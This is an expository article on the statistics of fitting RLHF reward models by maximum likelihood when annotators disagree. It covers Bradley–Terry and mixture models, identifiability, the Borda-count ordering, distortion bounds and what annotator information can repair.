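# Does fitting reward models by likelihood recover the intended objective from mixed preferences?

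## What is being fitted, and what would count as recovering the objective?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, fit reward models to human judgements and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the judgements are comparisons, because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

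Fitting usually means maximum likelihood, where the developer looks for the reward function that makes people's choices most probable. But annotators often want different things. For example, one may like short answers while another likes long ones. A developer can ignore these differences and fit one reward function to everybody, or assume that there are several kinds of annotator and fit a reward function to each. With either approach, the result may not match the designer's intended objective.

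### How the comparisons come about

In the simplest set-up, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, but that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer. The reward model is fitted to the prompt, the winner and the loser, without the annotator's reason. The annotator may have cared about the name or the caveat, or may just have liked getting a full sentence.

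Larger collections add rules and repeated judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, draws on responses from 17 models, pairs responses from two different models on each prompt, and requires three to five independent annotators per pair. Its guidelines asked annotators of code to consider comments and coding style, and annotators of multilingual prompts to penalise answers in the wrong language. Some developers ask for more than a choice between two responses. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images as well as text, describes annotators who compare several candidate responses on a five-level scale. The annotation interface may also matter. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes interface design as more art than science, since researchers have not studied well how subtle changes affect what people do.

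### The Bradley–Terry model and its likelihood

To turn choices into scores, one has to assume something about how scores produce choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person chooses response A over response B, for a prompt x, at

P(A over B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The log-likelihood of a whole dataset adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the choices that people made:

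ℓ(r) = ∑ᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, winnerᵢ) − r(xᵢ, loserᵢ)).

Suppose ten annotators compare A with B and seven choose A. Write d for r(A) − r(B). The log-likelihood is 7 log σ(d) + 3 log σ(−d), which comes to −6.93 at d = 0 and −7.27 at d = 2. The peak lies between them, at d = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85, where the value is −6.11 and the model gives A exactly the 70% that it got. So for a single pair, the fit just restates the vote. (Had all ten chosen A, there would be no peak at all: the likelihood would keep rising as d grew. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, mention a penalty on large values as one remedy.)

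The assumption becomes restrictive once there is a third response. If B also beats C seven times in ten, the two leads add up to 1.69, so the model must predict that A beats C about 84% of the time, however often people would actually choose A. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) states that comparison data fit a Bradley–Terry model if and only if, for a given prompt, each response can be assigned a positive number such that the odds of one response beating another are the ratio of their numbers.

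For language models, the reward model is a single function of the prompt and response rather than a separate number for each response, so it also scores responses that no annotator has seen. To build it, the developer takes a trained language model, replaces its output layer with one that returns a single score, and adjusts the network's weights to raise the log-likelihood. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, and the fit reduces to logistic regression on the difference in features between the winning and losing responses.

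Where annotators rank several responses, the Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea. It builds a ranking by choosing the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three responses,

P(A, then B, then C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C)).

With the leads from the example, A comes first with probability 0.62 and B then beats C with probability 0.70, so the full ranking has probability 0.43.

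*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that maximises the same likelihood without a separate reward model. It replaces r(x, y) with β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π is the policy (the language model being trained), π₀ is a fixed reference model, usually the one that training starts from, and β is a constant.

### Several types of annotator

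A vote of seven to three for A over B can arise in different ways. All ten people may find A slightly better but waver, or most may firmly prefer A while a minority firmly prefers B. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota) distinguishes lasting differences between people from passing randomness, and adds the possibility that some people would have answered "neither" if they had not been forced to choose.

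A mixture model makes room for lasting differences. It assumes K types of annotator, where type k makes up a share wₖ of the population and has its own reward rₖ. Nobody observes which type an annotator belongs to. Write dₖ for the winner's reward minus the loser's, as type k scores them. If the comparisons are anonymous, so that nothing links two answers from the same person, the likelihood is

L(anonymous) = ∏ᵢ ∑ₖ wₖ σ(dₖ(i)),

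with i running over comparisons. If each annotator h gives several answers j, and the dataset keeps track of who gave them, it is

L(by annotator) = ∏ₕ ∑ₖ wₖ ∏ⱼ σ(dₖ(h, j)).

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the by-annotator form to derive its fitting algorithm. The anonymous form sums over types separately for each comparison, because a new type is drawn every time. The by-annotator form sums once per person, whose type is drawn once and stays fixed across all their comparisons, so one person's answers are statistically dependent.

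A small case shows how much this matters. Take two prompts, each with a short and a long answer. In one population everybody is alike and picks the short answer with probability 0.7. In another, three quarters of the people pick it with probability 0.9 and the remaining quarter with probability 0.1. The second population also picks the short answer 70% of the time on each prompt (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7), so anonymous comparisons on these prompts cannot tell the two apart. Pairs of answers from the same person can:

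| Answers of one person on the two prompts | Everybody alike | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| short both times | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| one short, one long | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| long both times | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Having several annotators per comparison is different from having several comparisons per annotator. Three to five votes on a pair, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, give some idea of how people split on it, but we can't tell whether the same people dissent from one pair to the next without a record of who answered.

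### Identifiable, generically identifiable, consistent

Parameters are identifiable if no two different settings produce the same probabilities for everything observable. This depends on the model and the kind of data, not on sample size. In the example above, unlimited anonymous comparisons on the two prompts would determine the 70% figure exactly, but not which of the two populations produced it.

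Generic identifiability is a weaker condition. It allows exceptions, provided that they form a set of measure zero, which means that a randomly drawn parameter value would almost surely not be one of them. For instance, if two types have exactly the same reward, the data can't determine their shares, since any split between them gives the same choice probabilities. The exceptions still matter in practice, because parameter settings near an exception give nearly the same probabilities, and telling them apart takes a great deal of data.

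An estimator, the rule that turns a dataset into an estimate, is consistent if its estimates get arbitrarily close to the truth as the data grow. No estimator can be consistent for something that the data do not identify. For example, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), without annotator information no M-estimator (a broad class that includes maximum likelihood) can consistently estimate how much the reward difference between two responses varies from user to user. A dataset can grow by adding annotators who answer one question each or by adding more answers from each annotator, and a consistency result for one kind of growth need not hold for the other.

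Two ambiguities survive even in good cases, and neither does much harm. Since the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences, adding a constant to all rewards changes nothing that anyone could observe. For language models the constant may even vary with the prompt, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt only. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards which differ in this way give the same choice probabilities and also lead to the same optimal policy in RLHF, where the training objective includes a penalty for straying from the reference model. The constant becomes a nuisance only if somebody wants to compare the reward levels of different types, say to find out which type is worst off. (Doubling a reward is another matter, since that changes the predicted votes.)

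The other ambiguity is in how the types are numbered. Swapping the labels of types 1 and 2 doesn't change the likelihood, and three types can be numbered in six equivalent ways. Statisticians call this label switching, and they consider a mixture identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its parameters up to relabeling.

### What the designer might have wanted

None of these definitions includes an intended objective, so it has to be defined separately. People use the phrase to mean at least three different things.

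The designer may want each type's reward and its share of the population. That would suit a system that adapts to its users, or a study of what the public prefers. In the example, success would mean learning that three quarters like short answers and a quarter like long ones.

The designer may instead want a single reward that is fair to everyone, such as the average of the types' rewards weighted by their shares, or a compromise that protects the group that would do worst. Two designers could then agree on every type's reward and still disagree about the objective, because they disagree about how to combine them.

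The target may also be a standard independent of the annotators' tastes, and their choices only evidence of it. The PRISM question, for example, has a correct answer, and if three annotators in ten had preferred "Jacob Zuma", few designers would want to fit a second type to serve them better. The standard can also be the designer's own judgement, in which case an annotator who disagrees with the designer has made a mistake. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, as saying "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". One of their criteria for screening out annotators was agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

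Coyne sorts annotation by the role it gives to annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or hold a kind of authority as representatives of the population, like a small legislature. The fact can be what the community prefers, so "evidence" covers both a survey of tastes and a search for true answers. Coyne also finds that published instructions often leave the role unspecified. An annotator asked to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may wonder whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. Annotators who answer this differently will disagree even where their values match, and a mixture model could represent them as different preference types.

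### Four links

For a likelihood fit to recover the intended objective, four things have to hold, and they can fail separately.

Recovering the objective first requires a true model, meaning that some setting of its parameters matches how the choices arose. A single Bradley–Terry reward cannot reproduce circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The mixture model of Chidambaram and colleagues assumes that there are finitely many types of annotator, that an annotator's answers are independent given their type, and that the prompts they see do not depend on their type. They grant that real preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, but defend discrete types as a standard approximation in fields such as psychometrics and economics. Maximum likelihood still returns an answer when the model is false. Pukdee and colleagues show that a single Bradley–Terry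 fit then converges to the closest approximation to the real choice probabilities that the model allows.

Even when the model is correct, recovering the objective requires data that determine the model's parameters. A mixture model can describe both populations in the table, but anonymous answers to the two prompts cannot distinguish them. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, though collecting them differently might.

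An algorithm then has to find the parameters. For a single reward built from fixed features, the log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global one, so an algorithm that keeps increasing it will approach the best fit from any starting point. This isn't guaranteed for a mixture. The usual method, expectation–maximisation (EM), alternates between estimating each annotator's type and refitting the rewards, and Chidambaram and colleagues warn that its result can depend on the starting point. A run can therefore stop at the wrong rewards even when the data are enough to determine the right ones.

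Finally, the parameters have to represent what the designer wanted to reward. Suppose that annotators of factual questions like PRISM's always chose the longer answer. Even if the model were true, the parameters were identified and the algorithm reached the global maximum, a fit that recovered the annotators' reward exactly would give a designer who wanted correct answers a reward for length. The comparisons alone would not reveal this if the longer answers were also the correct ones. To detect it, the designer would need a comparison in which the shorter answer is correct, and an independent way to check which answer is correct.

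## What does a single reward model learn when annotators disagree?

A developer who fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons ignores who made each comparison. For each pair of responses to a prompt, even unlimited data would then give only the probability that the first response beats the second, averaged over the people who compared them. Pukdee and colleagues start from these probabilities, without assuming that any reward produced them, and analyze what happens when a Bradley–Terry model is fit to them by maximum likelihood.

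### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Write p for the real probability that A beats B, and q = σ(r(A) − r(B)) for the probability that the model predicts. With unlimited data, maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the average, over all the pairs that annotators compare, of

KL(p, q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly q predicts an event of probability p. It is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. Each pair counts in proportion to how often annotators compare it. The fit therefore picks the set of probabilities nearest to the annotators' actual probabilities, among all the sets a Bradley–Terry reward could produce. This is called a projection.

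If the real preference probabilities have the Bradley–Terry form, the fitted model can match them on every pair in the data, and how often each pair appears affects only the number of comparisons needed. Otherwise, the model must get the probabilities wrong for some pairs, and how often each pair appears determines which ones.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on simulated comparisons among 16 items. They distorted Bradley–Terry probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them, without changing the projection. Networks trained on the original and distorted data approached the same reward. But after 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points on the distorted data, compared with 2.8 on the original.

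The Bradley–Terry form can also hold when no annotator has such a reward. Suppose developers build each comparison by drawing the winner and the loser independently from two sources, such as a strong language model and a weak one. Then the form holds exactly, and the reward of a response is the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong source is to produce it than the weak one. If someone instead writes the winner by editing the loser, the two are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model may be wrong.

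### Circular majorities

When annotators disagree, their pooled preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model even if each annotator follows it perfectly. Suppose there are three equally common types of annotator. The first gives A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, the second gives them 0, 4 and 2, and the third gives them 2, 0 and 4. Two of the three types prefer A to B, and averaging over all three, A beats B with probability 0.59. B beats C with the same probability, and so does C against A.

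The rewards that a single model learns from these preferences depend on how often the developer asks about each pair. If all three pairs come up equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. If annotators almost never compare C with A, the fit can match the other two pairs by putting A's reward 0.38 above B's and B's 0.38 above C's. It then predicts that A beats C 68% of the time, when the true figure is 41%. If annotators almost never compare A with B instead, B gets the highest reward and A the lowest. The annotators' preferences are the same in all three cases, and collecting more data with the same mix of pairs wouldn't help.

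A bigger neural network wouldn't help either. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the problem with a quantity that they call triangle-curl. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that one response wins divided by the probability that it loses. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B are r(A) − r(B), so if one goes round a triangle everything cancels:

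log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0.

For the three types above, the sum is 3 × 0.38 ≈ 1.13. Triangle-curl is the average of this sum squared, taken over random triples of responses. Wills and colleagues prove that triangle-curl is zero if and only if the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model.

They then bound the excess loss, which is the average KL divergence that remains under the best available reward. It is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on how well the network can approximate the best-fitting score differences, and it shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The second is triangle-curl divided by 24, which doesn't depend on the network. The excess loss is also at least δ²/6 times triangle-curl, but the proof of this lower bound requires the real probabilities and the model's predictions to all lie between δ and 1 − δ.

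These bounds can be tight. For the three types, triangle-curl is 0.285 if the developer draws responses uniformly, which puts the excess loss between 0.008 and 0.012. The actual excess loss is 0.0116 for a reward that can give each response any score.

Triangle-curl can arise even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time, the majorities are consistent, but the log-odds around the triangle add up to 0.85. So any developer whose annotators disagree should expect some triangle-curl. It is hard to say how much there is in real preference data, because Wills and colleagues leave constructing an estimator to future work.

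### The fitted order follows the Borda count

The projection gives the best predictions on average, but a developer who trains a language model on the reward cares about which responses score highest. Under fairly simple conditions, one can work out the ranking of responses exactly.

Suppose that the developer draws both responses in each pair independently, picking response z with probability D(z), and that the reward can take any value for each response. At the peak of the likelihood, nudging the reward of a response y up or down makes no difference to first order. Setting that derivative to zero gives, for every y,

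∑ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = ∑ D(z) p(y, z),

where both sums run over all responses z, and p(y, z) is the real probability that y beats z. The right-hand side is the Borda count of y, its average probability of beating a randomly drawn response (with a draw against itself counting as one half). The left-hand side is the average that the model predicts. It rises with r(y), and apart from r(y) it contains the same terms for every response. So if y has a higher Borda count than y′, it must also have a higher fitted reward.

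Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for pairs drawn uniformly, with a small penalty on large rewards to guarantee that the likelihood has a maximum. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives the derivation for other choices of D and for DPO. The theorem assumes unlimited data and determines only the order of the rewards, not the distances between them. A real reward model shares its weights across millions of prompts and responses, so it will satisfy the conditions only roughly.

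Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Their main example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college, where the hidden context is family income. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read something else, so the fitted reward steers the chatbot away from the grant. This is slightly better for most users but seriously harms those who need the money. Averaged over all users, mentioning the grant has a greater benefit than leaving it out.

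The Borda count misses this because it records how people rank responses, not how much they care. In the paper's model, where each person always picks the response they like better, a response's Borda count is the share of responses that a person ranks below it, averaged over people. A student who can afford college only with the grant can do no more than rank the response about it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim that average reward is always better, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

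The Borda order matches the average order if individuals' differences from the population's average reward vary in the same way for every response and independently from one response to the next. This also requires a mild condition on the shape of the variation. These conditions might hold for annotators who share the same values but make random errors, but they don't hold for the Pell Grant, where the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of answer.

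Hidden context can affect reward models in practice. HH-RLHF is a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from a chatbot. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both. Many ways of mixing the two objectives would give a figure in between, so the result isn't specific evidence for the Borda count, but it does show that a single fit can produce a compromise that neither group of labels supports.

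The Borda count also depends on D, so the developer's choice of responses can change the ranking. The following example, from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, has two equally common types. The last two columns give the Borda counts when C makes up 2% of the draws and when it makes up a third, with A and B splitting the rest equally.

| Response | Reward, type 1 | Reward, type 2 | Average reward | Borda count, C at 2% | Borda count, C at a third |
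|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.500 | 0.524 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.453 | 0.468 |

B has the highest average reward and narrowly beats both A and C in direct comparisons. When C is rarely drawn, the fitted reward ranks B first. Raising C's share of the draws to 4% is enough to put A first, because A does better against C than B does.

To see how often this could happen with real opinions, the same paper took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and inferred a reward for each answer from how often groups of respondents gave it. For 306 of the questions, about 20%, some change in how often each answer came up would alter the Borda order, and for 136 it would alter the winner. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the draws from some answers to others was enough to change the order. The comparisons are hypothetical,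 since survey respondents never chose between pairs of answers, and the rewards rest on an assumed model of choice.

### Why anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average

Perhaps a better algorithm could take the same comparisons and recover the average reward. A case with only two responses rules this out. Suppose that 70% of annotators favour A by 1 unit of reward and 30% favour B by 4. People in the larger group choose A with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and people in the smaller group choose it with probability σ(−4) = 0.018. Altogether, A wins with probability

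0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517.

The fitted reward gap is log(0.517 / 0.483) ≈ 0.07 in favour of A, but the average reward gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, which favours B.

A second population in which everybody favours A by 0.07 would also choose A with probability 0.517, but there the average reward does favour A. Anonymous comparisons from the two populations have exactly the same distribution, so any algorithm that gets one population right will get the other wrong, however much data it has. The minority's strong preference disappears because the logistic function flattens out. Increasing B's lead in reward from 1 to 4 raises the chance that a person picks B only from 73% to 98%.

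*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves a more general result, which covers any number of responses and any continuous rule that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. In the simplest of its three proofs, a fraction 1/γ of the population, for some large number γ, has its rewards multiplied by γ, and everyone else becomes indifferent between all responses. The average reward stays the same because the larger rewards offset the smaller share of people who hold them. With γ = 100, 99% of the 70/30 population becomes indifferent, 0.7% favour A by 100 and 0.3% favour B by 400. B's average reward is still 0.5 higher, but A now wins 50.2% of comparisons.

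As γ grows, a dataset of any fixed size becomes indistinguishable from a series of coin flips, whatever the population's average ranking. An algorithm that worked for every average ranking would have to produce each one from the same coin flips with a better-than-chance probability. With n responses there are n! rankings, and their probabilities can't all exceed 1/n! because they add up to at most 1. So no algorithm can reliably beat a random guess.

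The proof requires an algorithm's sample size to depend only on the average reward, not on how people differ around it. Some heavily diluted populations may just need more data, but more data doesn't help in the 70/30 case, because the two populations give identical probabilities.

### What annotator information repairs

Pairs of answers from the same person can distinguish the two populations, as in the earlier example of short and long answers. If a person's two answers are independent given their reward, the probability that they pick A both times is 0.37 in the 70/30 population and 0.27 in the uniform one.

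*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses this to correct DPO. It fits a model to pairs of answers from the same annotator to estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies across annotators. It then adds a term for this variance to the likelihood. In a simulation with three types of annotator, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

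However, the correction is an approximation around the average gap and can fail when people differ a lot. In the 70/30 case, the formula gives a variance of about 1.7, but the true variance is 5.25. The corrected fit nearest to the original one then puts A ahead by 0.12, further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.07.

An exact repair exists if a representative of every type labels every comparison. Suppose there are K equally common types, and keep only the comparisons on which all of them agree. The probability that everybody chose A, given that they agreed, is

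σ(K × average gap),

because multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities adds up the reward gaps. Fitting this to the unanimous comparisons recovers the average reward.

Learning only from unanimous comparisons can mean discarding almost all the data. If the 70/30 population is split into ten equal groups, seven of which favour A by 1 and three of which favour B by 4, the groups' representatives would all agree in about one comparison out of 10,000. The paper proves that with more than three types, no loss function of the kind used in DPO can learn from the other 9,999 and still be consistent.

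The paper also tested this method on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types of annotator that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. An ordinary reward model, fitted to anonymous labels, agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test comparisons, and one fitted to unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. So the ordinary model can come close to the average even when the types have opposite preferences. The experiment didn't measure how much extra labelling it takes to get unanimous labels, because the researchers could simulate each comparison repeatedly until the three types agreed.

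A less wasteful option is to fit a reward to each type separately and average the results. This uses all the comparisons, but it requires knowing the types or recovering them from the data.

### How much average utility a single reward can lose

The dilution argument needs some people to care hundreds of times more than others. If there is a limit to how strongly anyone can prefer one response to another, the damage may be limited too. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate that limit. They assume that each user's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and that a user picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). β is the same for everyone and sets how consistently people choose the response they like better. The analysis covers one prompt at a time with unlimited comparisons, and the aim is to maximise average utility.

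The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst possible population, so 1 is the ideal value. The 70/30 case fits this framework with β = 4. The majority gives A a utility of 0.25 and B zero, and the minority gives B a utility of 1 and A zero. B then has an average utility of 0.3, which is 1.7 times the 0.175 achieved by a system that always chooses A.

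If each user contributes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many responses. To put a number on it, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a user would choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. That makes β about 4.6 and the bound about 2.34, so in the worst case even the best method gets less than half of the achievable utility.

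The proof again combines a small minority with strong preferences and a majority with weak ones. The minority gives one special response a utility of 1 and every other response zero. The majority gives the special response zero and every other response a tiny positive utility. With the right minority size, every response beats every other exactly half of the time. The comparisons then provide no information about which response is special, although its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other.

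A single Bradley–Terry fit can do worse than this. The table compares it with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats in more than half of comparisons, without fitting a reward. The last column adds the usual RLHF requirement that the policy stay close to a reference model.

| Method | Distortion if the policy is free | Distortion if the policy must stay near the reference model |
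|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry fit (RLHF or DPO) | at least about β for large β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |

At β = 4.6, the upper bound for a single fitted reward model with an unconstrained policy is about 5.5. This follows from the Borda result, because RLHF without a constraint puts all probability on the response with the highest Borda count.

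The exponential loss comes from the way the projection weights pairs. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all comparisons involve a response C, which most people like best. Most people also like A slightly better than B, but a tiny minority strongly prefers B. Because of the minority's votes, B does slightly better against C than A does. Since annotators hardly ever compare A with B directly, the fitted reward is higher for B. This does no harm as long as the policy can choose C. But if the reference model almost never produces C, a policy that has to stay close to it must choose between A and B, and it chooses B.

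The guarantee for a free policy also requires the developer to draw the two responses in each pair independently. If the draws depend on each other, the distortion of a single fit can be arbitrarily large. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

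These are worst cases, and the exponential one needs comparisons very different from what the reference model produces. It is an open question whether RLHF can do that badly when the compared responses come from the reference model itself. But developers don't always use responses from that model. The responses in *HelpSteer3-Preference* come from 17 different models, so anyone who uses the dataset to train another model fits a reward mostly to responses that their model didn't write.

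## Can anonymous pairwise comparisons reveal the types behind them?

To fit a separate reward to each type, a developer who doesn't know the annotators' types has to infer them from the comparisons. Anonymous comparisons show only the share of people who choose the first response in each pair.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that these numbers don't determine how preferences are distributed in the population. But *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if there are just two types, the numbers almost always determine both types. The results seem to conflict but are compatible, and seeing why requires knowing which populations produce the same votes.

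### Opposite camps cancel out

Chidambaram and colleagues model each person's reward as a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = β · ψ(x, y). ψ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing a response, such as its relevance and style, and β is the list of weights one person gives them. People differ in their weights, and f(β) is the share of the population with weights β (or the density, if the weights vary continuously).

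Suppose that half of the population has weights β and the other half has −β, so that whatever one camp likes, the other dislikes equally strongly. Write z for the lead in reward that people with weights β give to response A over response B. People with weights −β give A a lead of −z, so A wins with probability

½ σ(z) + ½ σ(−z) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). This is true for every pair. A population in which nobody cares about any difference between responses would also produce 50% on every pair, and so would two equal and opposite camps that disagree about something else entirely. Unlimited anonymous comparisons therefore don't reveal whether these people disagree, or what they disagree about.

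A tie on every single pair would at least make a developer suspicious. Opposite camps of unequal size don't give even that warning. If 60% of people have weights β and 40% have −β, A wins with probability

0.6 σ(z) + 0.4 (1 − σ(z)) = 0.4 + 0.2 σ(z).

If 20% of people have weights β and the other 80% are indifferent, A wins with probability 0.2 σ(z) + 0.8 × ½, which is the same number. In the table's example, people who like short answers pick the shorter one 90% of the time when the length difference is large and 70% when it is small.

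| Population | Shorter answer wins, large difference | Shorter answer wins, small difference | People who want long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% like short answers, 40% like long ones | 58% | 54% | 40% |
| 20% like short answers, 80% are indifferent | 58% | 54% | none |
| 20% like short answers, 40% like jokes, 40% dislike jokes | 58% | 54% | none |

A chatbot that always answered briefly would annoy 40% of the people in the 60/40 population and nobody in the other two populations. If a population includes people who like jokes and people who dislike them, the developer could please most people by finding out which group each person belongs to, but couldn't tell from the votes that the two groups exist.

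The 80% who are indifferent might also be people who would have declined to choose if the interface had let them, as Saravanan and colleagues suggest. They use abstentions and repeated questions to the same annotator to distinguish this possibility from stable differences between people.

### Only the imbalance between opposites shows up

Chidambaram and colleagues prove the case of equal camps as a lemma. The general rule below is derived from their model rather than quoted from them, and the derivation takes only a few lines.

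Let v be the difference in features between A and B. Averaged over the population, A wins with probability

P(v) = ∫ σ(β · v) f(β) dβ.

Now subtract ½, the probability of a coin flip. The quantity σ(β · v) − ½ is an odd function of β, which means that replacing β with −β flips its sign and leaves its size unchanged. A person with weights β pushes the vote away from 50% by exactly as much as a person with weights −β pushes it back. Grouping the population into such opposites gives

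P(v) − ½ = ½ ∫ (σ(β · v) − ½) (f(β) − f(−β)) dβ.

The comparison probabilities depend on the distribution f only through f(β) − f(−β), which is how far people with weights β outnumber people with the opposite weights. Replacing indifferent people with equal numbers of people with opposite weights therefore doesn't change these probabilities. The same is true for any choice rule, logistic or not, that depends only on the gap in reward and gives "A over B" and "B over A" probabilities that add up to one.

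Econometricians have studied a closely related problem, in which each person has their own weights and always picks the option that scores higher. In *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (2009), Gautier and Kitamura split f into an even part, which is the same at β and −β, and an odd part, which changes sign. They show that choice probabilities do not determine the even part. They recover the odd part under an assumption also used by Ichimura and Thompson (1998), and need a further assumption to recover all of f. *Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model* (2011) uses the same symmetry to estimate f from a finite sample.

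The surviving information, f(β) − f(−β), is enough to determine the average of β, because opposite values of β cancel in the average too. Each response has the same average reward in all three populations in the table, so a developer who only wants to maximise average reward doesn't need to tell the populations apart.

This is consistent with the earlier 70/30 example, which had only one pair of responses. There, 70% of people favoured A by 1, 30% favoured B by 4, and no algorithm could work out from anonymous votes which response had the higher average reward. If rewards are linear in the features, the developer can also ask about milder versions of the same contrast. When two responses differ a tenth as much, the majority favours the A-like response by 0.1 and the minority favours the B-like one by 0.4. The A-like response wins 48.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for A in the original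 pair, so the vote now agrees with the average reward, which favours B. This works because the logistic function is almost straight near zero, so a preference four times as strong moves the vote almost four times as much. However, the method relies on the reward really being linear, and it needs many votes because the results on such pairs are close to even.

The comparisons don't reveal how much people differ around that average, which agrees with the earlier result from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

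The formula also shows how much of a population can stay hidden. Suppose the responses vary enough for unlimited comparisons to determine f(β) − f(−β) everywhere. (This holds if feature differences fill a small region around zero and very large weights are rare enough.) In the 60/40 population, f(β) − f(−β) is 0.2 at the larger camp's weights, so at least 20% of people must have those weights. The other 80% could be any group in which every preference is balanced by its opposite, including one where everyone is indifferent. In general, the hidden part consists of everyone who is indifferent or can be matched with someone who wants exactly the opposite.

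Anonymous comparisons determine the full distribution of types if nobody is indifferent and no two people have exactly opposite preferences. Suppose that 60% of people care only about getting short answers and 40% care only about getting jokes. The difference between each type's share and the share with the opposite preference is then 0.6 for short answers and 0.4 for jokes. These differences add up to 1, which leaves no room for indifferent people or for opposites who cancel out, so no other distribution fits the data.

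### Five responses are enough for almost any two types

Zhang and colleagues assume no features. They take n items, such as responses to the same prompt, and let each of two types give each item its own reward. The types' shares are unknown, but the probability of every possible pairwise outcome is known exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove that if n is at least five, these probabilities determine both types' rewards and shares, up to swapping the labels, for all parameter values except a set of measure zero.

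Counting equations and unknowns shows why fewer than five items are not enough. Each pair gives one equation, so n items give n(n − 1)/2 equations. With K types, each type has n − 1 unknown rewards, since adding a constant to all its rewards doesn't change the comparison probabilities. The types' shares add K − 1 unknowns because they must sum to one, which makes Kn − 1 unknowns.

| Types | Items | Equations | Unknowns |
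|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
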